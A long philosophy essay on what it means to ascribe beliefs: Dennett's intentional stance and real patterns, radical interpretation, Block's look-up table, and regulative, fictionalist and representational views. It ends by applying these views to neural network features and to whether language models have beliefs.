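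To work out what a thing ought to believe, Dennett credits it with all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. If Nora has spent the morning in her kitchen, she presumably knows that the back door is open, but not how many tiles are on the floor. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. Nora may wrongly think the baker's is shut because she correctly believes that her neighbour said so and is usually reliable. The predictor first credits people with desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor also assumes perfect rationality at first and expects less when the predictions fail.

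Language lets us ascribe much more specific beliefs and desires, but it can also make them seem more precise than they are. For example, a customer who asks for baked beans doesn't expect the waiter to ask how many. Dennett thinks that people constantly have to put vague convictions into exact words, and that this tempts them to imagine beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that it was useful to ascribe beliefs to chess computers, not that they really had them. Ten years later he claimed that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This later claim is a form of interpretivism, the view that to have a belief is to be well interpreted as having it.

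### Interpreting Karl from scratch

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how someone could work out a person's beliefs, desires and language without knowing any of them beforehand. Davidson named this project radical interpretation in 1973, and Lewis replied the next year with a version about a man called Karl. As Chalmers explains, they disagreed about the evidence available: Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour, while Lewis's has all the physical facts about Karl, including what is happening in his brain.

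An interpreter who has only behaviour to go on must use the same evidence to work out both what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean. If Karl says "Es regnet" on a dry day, he may be wrong about the weather, or the words may not mean that it is raining. Davidson's solution was to assume that Karl is mostly right about what is in front of him, which is close to Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs. Lewis's interpreter could also check whether the brain state that rain causes in Karl is the one that makes him fetch his umbrella.

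If two people would behave identically in every situation but differed internally, Davidson's interpreter would have to give them the same beliefs, while Lewis's could give them different ones. Chalmers groups Dennett with Davidson and says programs like theirs have gradually fallen out of favour. For AI systems, he prefers something closer to Lewis's version, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts and any relevant facts about the surroundings.

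### One thousand choices

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which engineers use all the time even though they aren't physical parts of anything. He also defines his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. He wants to explain why beliefs are more like centres of gravity than like the lost sock centre.

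Dennett explains real patterns in terms of compression. A record contains a real pattern if some shorter description can reproduce it, whether or not anyone can find that description. If no shorter description can reproduce it, the record is random.

Suppose Nora's neighbour records 1,000 choices by a small robot. Each time, the robot can go to a red object on its left or one on its right, one nearer than the other. The neighbour wants to send the choices to a friend who already has a list of where the objects were each time. Sending "left" or "right" for each choice takes one bit, so the full record takes 1,000 bits.

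But in 950 cases the robot went to the nearer red object. The neighbour can send this rule and a list of the 50 exceptions. Giving each exception's number in the series takes about 10 bits, or 500 bits altogether. A better code uses very little space for the common outcome and more for the rare one. With the best such code, a choice that fits the rule takes log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.074 bits on average and an exception takes log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.32 bits:

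950 × 0.074 + 50 × 4.32 ≈ 286 bits

Stating the rule takes, say, another 100 bits, for a total of 386. This is far less than 1,000, so the pattern is real by Dennett's test. If the rule had fitted only 500 choices, the exceptions would have taken the full 1,000 bits, and including the rule would only have made the description longer.

Dennett points out that calling the whole record "Fred" and sending only the name wouldn't generally shorten the message, because the naming system would have to cover all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records. A typical name would therefore be about as long as the record.

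The compression shows that the robot's choices follow a pattern that someone could use to predict them. It doesn't show that the robot contains a state that stands for red objects or for distance. It also isn't yet a reason to talk about beliefs, since the rule doesn't mention any. Talking about beliefs and desires becomes useful when the situations vary more. Suppose the neighbour puts up fences, hides some objects and moves others while the robot is watching. A rule about movements might need a new clause for each change, making it longer than "it wants red objects and goes where it believes they are", which could cover them all.

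Another rule may compress the same record equally well. Nearer objects often look brighter, so the rule "goes to the brighter red object" might also fit 950 choices, though not exactly the same ones.

Dennett's example is the Game of Life, which John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and all other cells go off or stay off. Some groups of cells seem to move. A "glider" of five cells appears to travel diagonally across the grid, though no cell moves. Enough such groups can be combined to build a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program.

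William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with a computer of this kind inside it would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Someone who knew the rule could predict the next chess move perfectly by calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the chess game could predict the move by looking for the best one, with some risk of error. The first person could know the state of every cell and still not notice that a chess game was being played.

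### Why does talk about belief work?

Fodor thought that behaviour shows the pattern of a person's beliefs because the same pattern is in the person's brain. People's slips and the observer's mistakes make the pattern harder to see. Dennett thinks the pattern could also come from many small causes, none of which is anything like a belief.

Dennett illustrates this with two ways of making a striped picture. In one, a program prints black and white bars and then adds random specks. In the other, it scatters dots more thickly in some places than in others, then repeatedly picks a small slit and gives every dot in it the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appear, although the program has no instruction to draw bars. Dennett suggests that speech has a similar effect, because words are separate items and make whatever lies behind them in the mind look equally separate.

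Stich wrote in 1988 that connectionist models had made Dennett's doubts about inner beliefs more plausible. Until then, Fodor's side could say that sentence-like states in the brain were the only serious explanation of why we can predict what people do from their beliefs. Neural networks made other explanations seem possible. But Stich thought this was bad for Dennett too, since it might mean, as he later argued with Ramsey and Garon, that there were no beliefs. The usefulness of the word "belief" wouldn't show that beliefs exist, since lawyers who are atheists still talk about "acts of God".

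Dennett's paper three years later can serve as a reply. Astrologers also claim to find patterns in people's lives, but they make their fortunes by selling the patterns, never by betting on them. People who predict behaviour by attributing beliefs do win such bets. Attributing beliefs also shows what to change to get a different result. A "Free Lunch" sign outside a restaurant draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York can read it, and changing the sign's meaning has more effect than changing its colour. Dennett sees no reason to deny that something is a cause if altering it reliably alters something else.

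False theories can make good predictions too, so winning bets may not be enough to show that someone has beliefs. That depends on what the word "belief" commits people to. *Mind Re-ascribed* (Mölder, 2017) quotes Dennett's comparison between everyday mental concepts and dust. Scientists discovered that water is H₂O, but they couldn't discover that there is no dust, because calling something dust involves no claim about its hidden nature. If belief is like dust, no discovery about brains or networks could show that nobody believes anything. The Inspector Clouseau example suggests that belief is not quite like dust, because people expect there to be an answer to whether he reasoned from the hotel or the train, and the answer may depend on something that his behaviour doesn't show.

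### Beliefs that nobody has noticed

Interpretivism can seem to imply that Nora would lose her beliefs when nobody was around to interpret her. Some of Dennett's early remarks encourage this reading, such as his claim that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempts to predict it.

Someone can be interpretable as having a belief without anyone interpreting them, just as a glass can be breakable without anyone breaking it. Slors (2017), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, gives the example of John, who believes that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands. John would say "Amsterdam" if asked for the capital, and would point to the city if given a map. No interpreter decides whether these things are true of John, and they may be true even if nobody ever asks him.

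Slors uses the same idea to answer the charge that interpretivists only pretend that people have minds. To pretend that John has a belief, they would have to say something about him beyond what he would do, and know that it was false. Slors argues that a belief attribution has no such further content. Someone who thinks "John believes" also describes a hidden inner state won't accept this, and Slors concedes that many people think of the mind in roughly that way.

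The length of a description still depends on the language an observer chooses. "Goes to the nearer red object" is short in English, but it would be long in a language without words for colours. McAllister observes that data contain many patterns, and that it is hard to say which are evidence of something in the world. Mathematics partly solves the problem of language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of a record differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate one language into the other. That difference matters little for a very long record, but it could change the result for 1,000 choices.

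*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, which measures how difficult it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program can do the interpreting. For the robot, the program might only have to convert wheel movements into "left" and "right". To interpret the ripples on a pond as playing chess, the program would need a separate entry matching each ripple to a move, so the chess would be in the program rather than the pond.

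### What does a thermostat believe?

Dennett says the strategy works on thermostats, which can be described as turning off the boiler when they believe the room is warm enough. He says it also works on clams, apple trees and even lightning. The trees can be described as cautious about concluding that spring has come, and an electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground. Many philosophers see this list as a good reason to reject the theory.

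One reply is that attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing to our understanding of it. "It turns the boiler off at 20 degrees" is at least as short as a description of what the thermostat wants and thinks, and it gives the same predictions, so compression is no reason to prefer the intentional stance here. Compression is a reason to prefer it for chess programs, because nobody has a design-stance description that is equally easy to use.

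In his reply, Dennett accepts that the thermostat has a few very thin beliefs. They are hardly about the room at all, because the same switch could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to a float. Suppose engineers gave it cameras to see who was in the room, a way to check the weather forecast and the ability to order fuel. Each addition would make it harder to find another situation in which the same device would work, so its states would be more definitely about the room. Dennett thinks belief does not suddenly begin at any point in this series.

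This explains what the thermostat lacks, but it stretches the ordinary word "belief". Slors, who defends interpretivism, objects that Dennett separates the word's meaning from its actual use when he lets thermostats have beliefs. John's belief that Amsterdam is the capital would lead him to do countless different things, while the belief Dennett attributes to a thermostat would lead it to do only about two.

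### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's conversation by looking up each reply. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own, although it would talk as well as its programmers.

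Block used the example to argue against the idea that intelligence is a capacity to behave in certain ways, but it also works against Dennett. We could predict the machine's answers from the intentional stance just as well as we predict a person's. It would tell people that Paris is the capital of France, correct anyone who said it was Lyon and give sensible advice about trains. If successful prediction is all there is to belief, the machine believes what it says.

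A common reply is that nobody could build the table. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need replies for 10⁶⁰ different conversations, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So for any machine we are likely to meet, successful prediction is excellent evidence that it uses something better than a table. But Block's point was about what intelligence is, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

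Another reply is to extend the record to what happens inside the system, since the compression test isn't restricted to outward behaviour. In Leela's network, a state that stood for the third move helped to predict what happened inside the network and what the network did after researchers changed its activations. By contrast, the table's inner workings can be described briefly as "find the matching entry and print the next line", and ascribing beliefs about Paris to the machine would not shorten that description. On this version of the test, the beliefs are useful only for describing the table's contents, where they reflect what the programmers thought.

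This seems the better reply, but it gives up part of the original view. If internal facts can show that a perfectly predictable talker has no beliefs, then behaviour isn't enough for belief, and Lewis was right to let his interpreter examine Karl's brain. An interpretivist could accept this without going back to Fodor, because the internal facts don't have to include a sentence for every belief.

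The difficulty remains despite a recent theorem. *General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices. But because the method uses only the choices, it would recover the same model from a giant lookup table that produced the same choices.

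### Two interpretations of Ella

Davidson accepted that two interpretations of a person could fit all the evidence equally well, but he thought this was harmless. The same air temperature can be given as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because those two readings never conflict, as two interpretations of a person can.

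Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behavior well and usually agree. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. They may disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or even about whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett holds that the patterns they see could both be real, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the true account of Ella's mind.

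Still, not every interpretation will do. Someone who insists that Ella didn't think the gun was loaded may have to add that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then explain why she made that mistake. As such excuses pile up, the interpretation is no longer a short description.

Two interpretations of the robot can do equally well. Suppose the rule that it goes to the nearer object and the rule that it goes to the brighter one each have 50 exceptions, with none in common. The rules then disagree on 100 choices, and each is right on 50 of them. A third description accounts for all the choices in fewer bits. It says that the robot always goes to an object that is both nearer and brighter, and that if there isn't one, it may go either way. Stating the two rules takes 100 bits each. The 900 choices on which they agree take no further bits, and the other 100 take one bit each.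 The total is 300 bits, compared with 386 for either rule on its own. The friend should conclude that the robot responds to both distance and brightness.

Now suppose the two rules share 40 of their exceptions and each has only 10 of its own. They then give different answers for only 20 choices. Combining them would save only about 25 bits, which is fewer than are needed to state the second rule. The two rules still score equally, so the test gives no reason to prefer one or to combine them.

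So Dennett's kind of indeterminacy is most likely to last when the rival interpretations seldom disagree. Ella's case could be like this, and it shows that a rare disagreement can matter a lot. The compression test counts her decision to live or die as one entry, just like her choice of dinner.

Brown and Jones could learn more by examining what happened in Ella's brain just before she acted. Dennett agrees, but says they would then be leaving the intentional stance. He thinks neither has to give up his interpretation because of details that both had agreed to ignore. Someone who wants to know what Ella really believed might reply that they should therefore stop ignoring those details. Such details are available for a neural network, and the neighbour could also test the robot with more objects that are near but dim.

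### Measuring agency

*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It compares describing a system as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which does whatever best achieves a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based only on its behaviour. The researchers tried this on objects moving around a small grid.

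The calculation is closely related to compression, because a description that is one bit shorter counts as twice as probable. Suppose the best agent description of a robot took 386 bits, including the exceptions, and the best device description took 396. If both kinds of description were equally likely initially, the odds would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of the agent description. The two descriptions might well be the same length if the robot moved across an open floor, but the agent description would be favoured if the robot found its way round obstacles.

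*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. If someone rewired a heating system so that turning the boiler on cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would keep turning it on as the room got colder, so by this test it is not an agent. A trained network with fixed weights might also fail, unless the test allowed retraining under the new conditions. The result therefore depends on whether the system being tested includes the process that made it.

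*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a system by how much better someone can predict it by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The prediction assumes that the system chooses better options more often, but not always. For the neighbour's robot, random guessing leaves one bit of uncertainty per choice. Assuming that its goal is to reach the nearer red object reduces this to about 0.286 bits, so it scores about 0.71 bits per choice. The score would be 1 for a robot that always went to the nearer object and 0 for one that chose at random.

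The score is for the robot paired with a particular goal. Choosing the brighter object as the goal would give the same score, so the measure doesn't remove the indeterminacy. It also wouldn't distinguish a robot that plans its route from a table that lists the same choices.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues instead measured how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal it has been given. They tested those abilities on smaller tasks, then compared the model's result on the whole task with the result those abilities should have made possible. For example, a model that can measure and stack blocks might build a lower tower than it could because it measured only a few of them. Most models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the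 models had only a moderate effect.

A low score could mean that the model pursues the goal weakly, that the smaller tasks gave too high an estimate of what the model can do when it has to combine its abilities, or even that the model was pursuing something else, such as a short answer. In Dennett's procedure, too, a failed prediction doesn't show whether to revise the beliefs, the desires or the assumption that the system is rational.

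## Can mental statements be useful without describing anything?

Functionalists and Dennett disagree about what a statement about someone's beliefs describes, but they agree that it describes something, even if only a pattern in what the person does. Other philosophers think description isn't its main purpose. Suppose Nora is out of bread but stays at home, and her neighbour explains, "She believes the shop is shut." He might be giving his listener permission to draw conclusions about her, holding her to a standard, or telling a useful story in which something is written inside her head.

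### Tickets for inferences

Ryle pointed out that if beliefs were hidden episodes, nobody could check what another person believed. Yet teachers, magistrates and friends talk about other people's minds every day and know how to correct what they get wrong. When a boy ties a granny knot instead of a reef knot, his teacher can decide whether it was his fault by finding out whether he had learnt to tie reef knots and whether anything prevented him from tying one. She doesn't have to find out whether a hidden act of will came before the knot.

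Ryle explained how people use such statements by comparing them with scientific laws. Someone who knows that longer pendulums swing more slowly can measure two pendulums and infer which is slower. Ryle called a law an "inference-ticket", a season ticket that entitles people to go from one factual statement to another. Statements about a person's dispositions aren't laws, because they mention a particular person, but people use them in a similar way. Someone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer from "He has read a telegram in French" that he has understood it.

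Ryle treated belief as a disposition, so on his account the neighbour's statement is an "inference-ticket". It entitles the listener to infer that Nora won't go out for bread, that she would tell a visitor not to bother, and that she would be surprised to see someone leaving the shop with a loaf.

Ryle's argument shows that people can use inference tickets without knowing about any mechanism behind them, but not that there is no mechanism. Someone could object that such inferences are safe only if some inner state connects what Nora has seen with what she does. Ryle compared this to demanding rails for the inference to run on. People who believe in the rails infer them from the fact that the ordinary inferences work, and they would then need more rails to support that inference.

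Issuing a ticket may also be a way of describing something. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* gives the example of a bank customer who wonders what containers the bank uses for his "anti-cash". He has misunderstood his bank statement, which reports how he stands with the bank, not anything about containers in the building. Similarly, the neighbour's ticket is good only if Nora would do what it entitles people to expect. Ryle accepted that dispositional statements can be true, but denied that they report incidents, whether public or hidden. His view is therefore closer to the functional reading than his talk of tickets suggests.

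### Holding people to their beliefs

Ryle also noticed that people use mental concepts to prescribe as well as to describe, and on the regulative view, prescribing is more basic. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, contrasts this view with the standard one, on which people ascribe beliefs to explain and predict behaviour, much as scientists propose hypotheses. She thinks people use talk about beliefs primarily to shape minds, including their own, to fit shared norms. De Bruin explains that supporters call this "mindshaping", in contrast with mindreading.

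McGeer uses chess as her model. If someone moves a bishop like a knight, her opponent thinks one of them has made a mistake, and they settle who it was. He doesn't try to work out which other rules she might be following. Players who have learnt to follow the rules can also understand and predict each other's moves in a way a beginner can't.

The norms for beliefs and desires are more complicated. According to McGeer, they cover what it is appropriate to believe given the evidence, what to want, and what to do given both. When the neighbour says that Nora believes the shop is shut, he applies these norms to her. She ought to have a reason for thinking so, such as a sign on the door, and she ought to change her mind if she sees people coming out with loaves. If she sets off with a shopping bag, he can ask her why, and she owes him an answer.

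This also gives a different explanation of why predictions from beliefs succeed. Zawidzki describes concepts of this kind as tools that make people better thinkers and more predictable. The neighbour can predict what Nora will do partly because other people have been correcting Nora since she was a child.

But a squirrel runs up a tree because it is afraid of a dog, even though nobody has corrected its behaviour. McGeer replies that any creature flexible enough to survive in a changing world must roughly conform to the core norms. This is plausible, but then some of the pattern exists before anyone regulates it, so an ascription can describe it. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, adds that people use beliefs to explain fallacies and other behaviour that isn't rational. For example, if someone bets on red because he thinks a run of black makes red more likely, his belief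 explains the bet even though the belief violates a norm of evidence.

Supporters of the regulative view could say that an explanation needn't name a cause. In *Anxiety about the internal*, Jacobson gives the example of a birthday cake that is a perfect gift until it gives its recipient a rash. The ingredients caused the rash, but the cake was a perfect gift because of its place in a social setting. In her view, explaining an action by a desire may likewise relate the person to social norms without adding a cause to those in the brain.

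Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, discuss the related claim that the basic function of everyday psychology is to warn, promise, congratulate and so on. They report that philosophers who deny that beliefs exist usually accept that everyday psychology has these uses, but insist that it is also a causal theory, and a false one. A sentence can both warn and describe. "The bridge is down" is a warning because it describes the bridge. Similarly, holding Nora to a belief seems to presuppose that she has it, since it would be unfair to reproach her for acting against a belief she never had.

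### A note that nobody wrote

In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars imagined a people who could talk only about public objects and behaviour. A genius called Jones then proposes that their speech results from inner episodes that resemble speech, much as scientists proposed molecules to explain how gases behave. He teaches the others this theory, and they eventually learn to apply it to themselves without watching their own behaviour. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that Jones's theory might be wrong, in which case everything these people say about their own thoughts might be false.

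In Adam Toon's version of the story, Jones offers a set of metaphors, in which memory is like a notebook and desire is like a shopping list, and warns that nobody really has these things inside them. This is the basis of Toon's mental fictionalism, the view that talk about mental states is a useful pretence. The neighbour speaks as if Nora carried an inner note with "The shop is shut" written on it and checked it before going out. He isn't claiming that the note exists, so brain researchers wouldn't prove him wrong if they failed to find it.

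Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, contrasts telling a neighbour "Your cat is on my porch" with telling a niece "Your giraffe is on my spaceship" during a game. The remark about Nora isn't quite like either. *Mental Fictionalism*, a critique of Toon, explains that his version relies on Kendall Walton's idea of make-believe directed at a real object, or prop. Someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy uses the pretence that Italy is a boot only as a quick way of saying where Lecce is. Similarly, the imaginary note is a quick way of saying how Nora is likely to behave.

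Parent (2024) finds an earlier hint of this view in W. V. Quine, who called ascribing an attitude a "dramatic act". The neighbour briefly acts the part of Nora and says what he would say in her place.

Most people who talk about beliefs don't feel that they are pretending. Toon says that the story of an inner world is central to ordinary talk and that we can't avoid telling it. But if nobody can stop pretending, it is hard to see how the pretence differs from sincere belief. Pretending also seems to be a mental activity, so a fictionalist would have to treat "He is pretending" as part of the same story, or explain pretending as something people do, without mentioning what they think.

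Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, separates understanding other minds from using words like "belief", and warns against treating the words as direct evidence of how the understanding works. People often repeat an expression they only partly understand, such as "old-timer's disease" for Alzheimer's. So their use of "believes" proves neither that they are applying a theory of inner states nor that they are pretending.

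### "If she believes it is shut"

Logic gives a harder test of all these views. Consider this argument:

1. If Nora believes that the shop is shut, she will stay at home.
2. Nora believes that the shop is shut.
3. So she will stay at home.

The argument is valid: if both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. But someone who states only the first premise hasn't said that Nora believes anything. He hasn't issued a ticket about her or held her to a standard either. If "Nora believes that the shop is shut" got its meaning from doing one of those two things, it would mean one thing in the second premise and something else, or nothing, in the first. The argument would then be no better than "If she is at the bank, her feet are wet; she is at the bank, paying in a cheque; so her feet are wet," which uses "bank" in two senses.

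This is the embedding problem, or Frege–Geach problem. Peter Geach raised it in the 1960s against philosophers who held that calling an action good or voluntary doesn't describe it. The descriptive and functional readings avoid the problem because they give the clause the same meaning whether or not anyone asserts it.

A follower of Ryle could say that the first premise is an inference ticket too. It entitles anyone who accepts that Nora believes the shop is shut to conclude that she will stay at home. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion is then refusing to draw an inference he has already accepted as legitimate. This explains why he is inconsistent, but not yet why the truth of the premises would guarantee the truth of the conclusion even if nobody had ever accepted them.

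Fictionalists can say that the words keep their usual meaning within the story, so the argument is valid there. But the conclusion is about what the real Nora will do. To explain how the story supports that conclusion, fictionalists need to say which facts about Nora make the pretence appropriate. The first premise then conveys that she will stay at home if those facts hold, and the second conveys that they do.

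The best reply distinguishes what a sentence means from what people do by asserting it. Someone who asserts "The bridge is down" may be giving a warning. In "If the bridge is down, we'll take the ferry", the same words still describe a state of the bridge, but the speaker isn't using them to warn anyone. Likewise, the neighbour's sentence could describe Nora in both premises, and he could be holding her to something only when he asserts it.

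Some accounts of knowledge already have this structure. In *Not expressivist enough*, Pérez Navarro, Fernández Castro and colleagues (2019) explain that expressivists don't think "Nora knows that the shop is shut" states a fact, but usually allow it a factual component, part of which is that she believes the shop is shut. The researchers extend expressivism to belief as well, so this component can no longer be assumed to be a plain fact. *Folk psychology without metaphysics* (2023) defends an expressivist analysis, but says that the problems with such hybrid accounts led to a strong rejection of expressivism about attitudes.

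The missing fact is probably the pattern of what Nora does and would do. If so, the reply succeeds by adopting the functional reading of what the sentence means. McGeer could accept this, because her main claim is about what the practice of ascribing beliefs is for. Accepting it would be a bigger concession for someone who says that the sentence describes nothing.

### Egan on sums and cups

Scientists' talk of representation raises a similar question. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) divides a computational account of an ability into the theory proper and a gloss. The theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and which facts about the surroundings make computing it useful. The gloss is an explanation, in familiar terms, of what the mechanism's states represent.

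One of her examples is a model of how people reach for things. The brain works out where the hand and the target are, subtracts the hand's position from the target's, and converts the result into movements of the joints. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (35, 50), the difference is (25, 30). A sailor who knew the positions of his ship and some buried treasure could do the same subtraction to set his course. Egan concludes that the mechanism's states essentially represent vectors, because otherwise it wouldn't be subtracting them. They represent hands and cups only in the gloss, which researchers add to explain reaching.

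This familiar kind of content could belong to the theory only if it were both essential and naturalistic. Content is essential if a state with different content, or none, would be a different type of state. It is naturalistic if it depends on some relation to the world that scientists can specify without words such as "means" or "represents".

Egan uses an imaginary visual mechanism, Visua, to argue that the content isn't essential. Visua's states correlate with the edges of nearby objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, which helps creatures there see what is around them. The two mechanisms compute the same function in the same way, but a scientist would say that one represents edges and the other shadows. Egan then imagines a textbook for both planets that says the states represent "edgedows", a category that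 includes both. Sales on Earth fall because readers need an appendix to connect the theory to their own eyesight.

She also denies that the content is naturalistic. In her view, no naturalistic relation settles what the signal in the frog's brain represents, so researchers choose a content for it based partly on what they want to explain and what their readers will find easy to follow.

Egan still allows for error. In poor light, Visua may respond to a shadow as if it were an edge. Egan counts this as misrepresentation, but only relative to the task of seeing, since the mechanism has done its usual calculation correctly. Her theory proper also includes the fact that certain sharp changes in light usually coincide with the boundaries of objects. A supporter of an informational theory might say that this fact, together with the way the animal uses the states, gives the states their content.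 Egan would reply that the states correlate with too many other things.

### Two kinds of face cell

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts both of Egan's demands and argues that content meets them in a study of monkeys by Chang and Tsao (2017). Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape (such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes) and 25 for appearance (such as skin texture). Each face cell they studied seemed to compute the dot product of these numbers and its own list of 50, multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

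Suppose, for simplicity, that a face has one number for shape, 3, and one for appearance, 2. A cell with the list (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, so it responds only to shape. A cell with the list (0, 1) gives 2 and responds only to appearance. Both cells compute a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that this function doesn't distinguish them. Chang and Tsao distinguished such cells by which aspect of the face they encoded, which Heemskerk takes to be their content.

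Egan could answer that taking a dot product with (1, 0) is a different function from taking one with (0, 1). Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines those numbers. Researchers find them by watching how the cell responds to faces, and without that connection to faces, the numbers wouldn't explain how monkeys recognise anyone. But how researchers find the numbers doesn't show that the connection has to be called content, since Egan's theory already allows for facts about the surroundings.

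Heemskerk has a stronger answer to the second demand. What a cell can represent depends on what the animal can detect and on what later parts of its brain can recover from the cell. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds treat every rate above 50 as 50. A scientist with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain couldn't. The difference between green and blue is therefore not part of what the neuron represents, however convenient it might be for the scientist to say so. (Chang and Tsao showed that they could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells. Heemskerk accepts that researchers still have to test whether the monkey's brain recovers the same information.)

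To show that the content is essential, he imagines that all faces become alike but give off distinctive sounds, and that the shape cells come to respond to those sounds. The monkey either could no longer recognise faces or would need a different calculation to do so. But this example changes the signals that reach the cells, whereas Egan's example of two planets keeps the computation the same. The limits on what later areas can recover would also be the same on both planets, so we couldn't use them to tell whether Visua represents edges or shadows.

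### Labels for features

Reading a feature from a neural network also often involves taking the dot product of the activations and the numbers that define the feature's direction. A feature for doors and a feature for dogs differ only in those numbers, so the dispute about face cells applies almost directly to the features' labels.

On Ryle's account, the label on the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude is a ticket for making certain inferences, and researchers should say which ones. It may entitle them to expect that the model will mention the bridge if they increase the feature's activation, without entitling them to infer that any text that activates the feature is about that bridge and no other. For a fictionalist, people who use the label are talking as if the model contained a note about the bridge. This is harmless unless they expect the feature to have the other properties of a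 note, such as making a statement.

The regulative view is harder to apply, because nobody can ask a feature to explain itself. But developers could use the label as a standard and retrain the network whenever the feature was active for the wrong bridge. This retraining would make the label more accurate.

For Egan, the label is a gloss. The theory would give the direction, the computation it contributes to and the relevant facts about the text the model works on. An identical network that worked on different material might deserve different labels, just as Visua does on another planet. Researchers would still need labels to explain what the numbers have to do with writing about bridges.

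Heemskerk's conditions would allow some labels in the theory. Researchers would have to define the property precisely, propose how the rest of the system recovers it, and show that it helps the system deal with something outside itself. In the Othello network, *belongs to the player about to move* has an exact definition, and interventions showed that later layers use it. It less clearly meets the last condition, since there was no physical board. "Sycophancy" is further from meeting the conditions. Researchers would first have to define it well enough to vary it separately from politeness, and then find out whether later layers respond differently to the two.

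## Do language models have beliefs on these readings?

Suppose Nora asks a language model for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra", and she tells her neighbour that the model believes Canberra is the capital. On the descriptive reading, she is right only if the model has an internal state that has that content and works as a belief. On the functional reading, she is right if the model does enough of what a believer would do, such as correcting someone who says "Sydney" and directing someone who wants to visit Parliament House to Canberra. On the non-descriptive reading, she is doing something like telling her neighbour how far he can rely on the model.

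*Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that people naturally say a model knows what the capital is, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so the model has a belief. But people also say that a satnav knows the way home, and anyone who doubts that the model believes anything will also doubt that it knows anything.

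### Representing without believing

Goldstein and Levinstein apply two tests to language models, asking whether the models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They conclude that the models have the representations, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions.

To test whether language models have representations, they take conditions from the main theories of content and argue that the models meet each one. Some of their newer evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku took from a prompt to its answer. When the model wrote poetry, features for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that ended in one of them. It also answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. The same core features were active for a concept in English,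 French and Chinese, which is some evidence against the worry that models store only facts about particular words.

But suppositions represent things too, and *Are language models rational?* points out that beliefs have a special standard of correctness, which is truth. So the descriptive reading requires a state that has the right content and is supposed to be true.

A model might meet this requirement if it internally marked some claims as true and others as false, and used those marks to decide what to write. Burns and colleagues (2023) and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that models make this distinction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) argued that the studies were flawed, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open. The question is hard to settle partly because a mark for *true* and a mark for *what most writers would accept* would agree on nearly every sentence in the training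 text. To tell the two marks apart, researchers would have to test the model on claims that are true but widely disbelieved.

The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests another obstacle. She argues that people have a belief only if they ought to change it when given strong evidence against it, and that they ought to do this only if they can. A model's weights don't change after training, so it may seem unable to change its mind, and so to lack beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence within a conversation. If Nora shows a model convincing reports that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, its later answers may reflect this.

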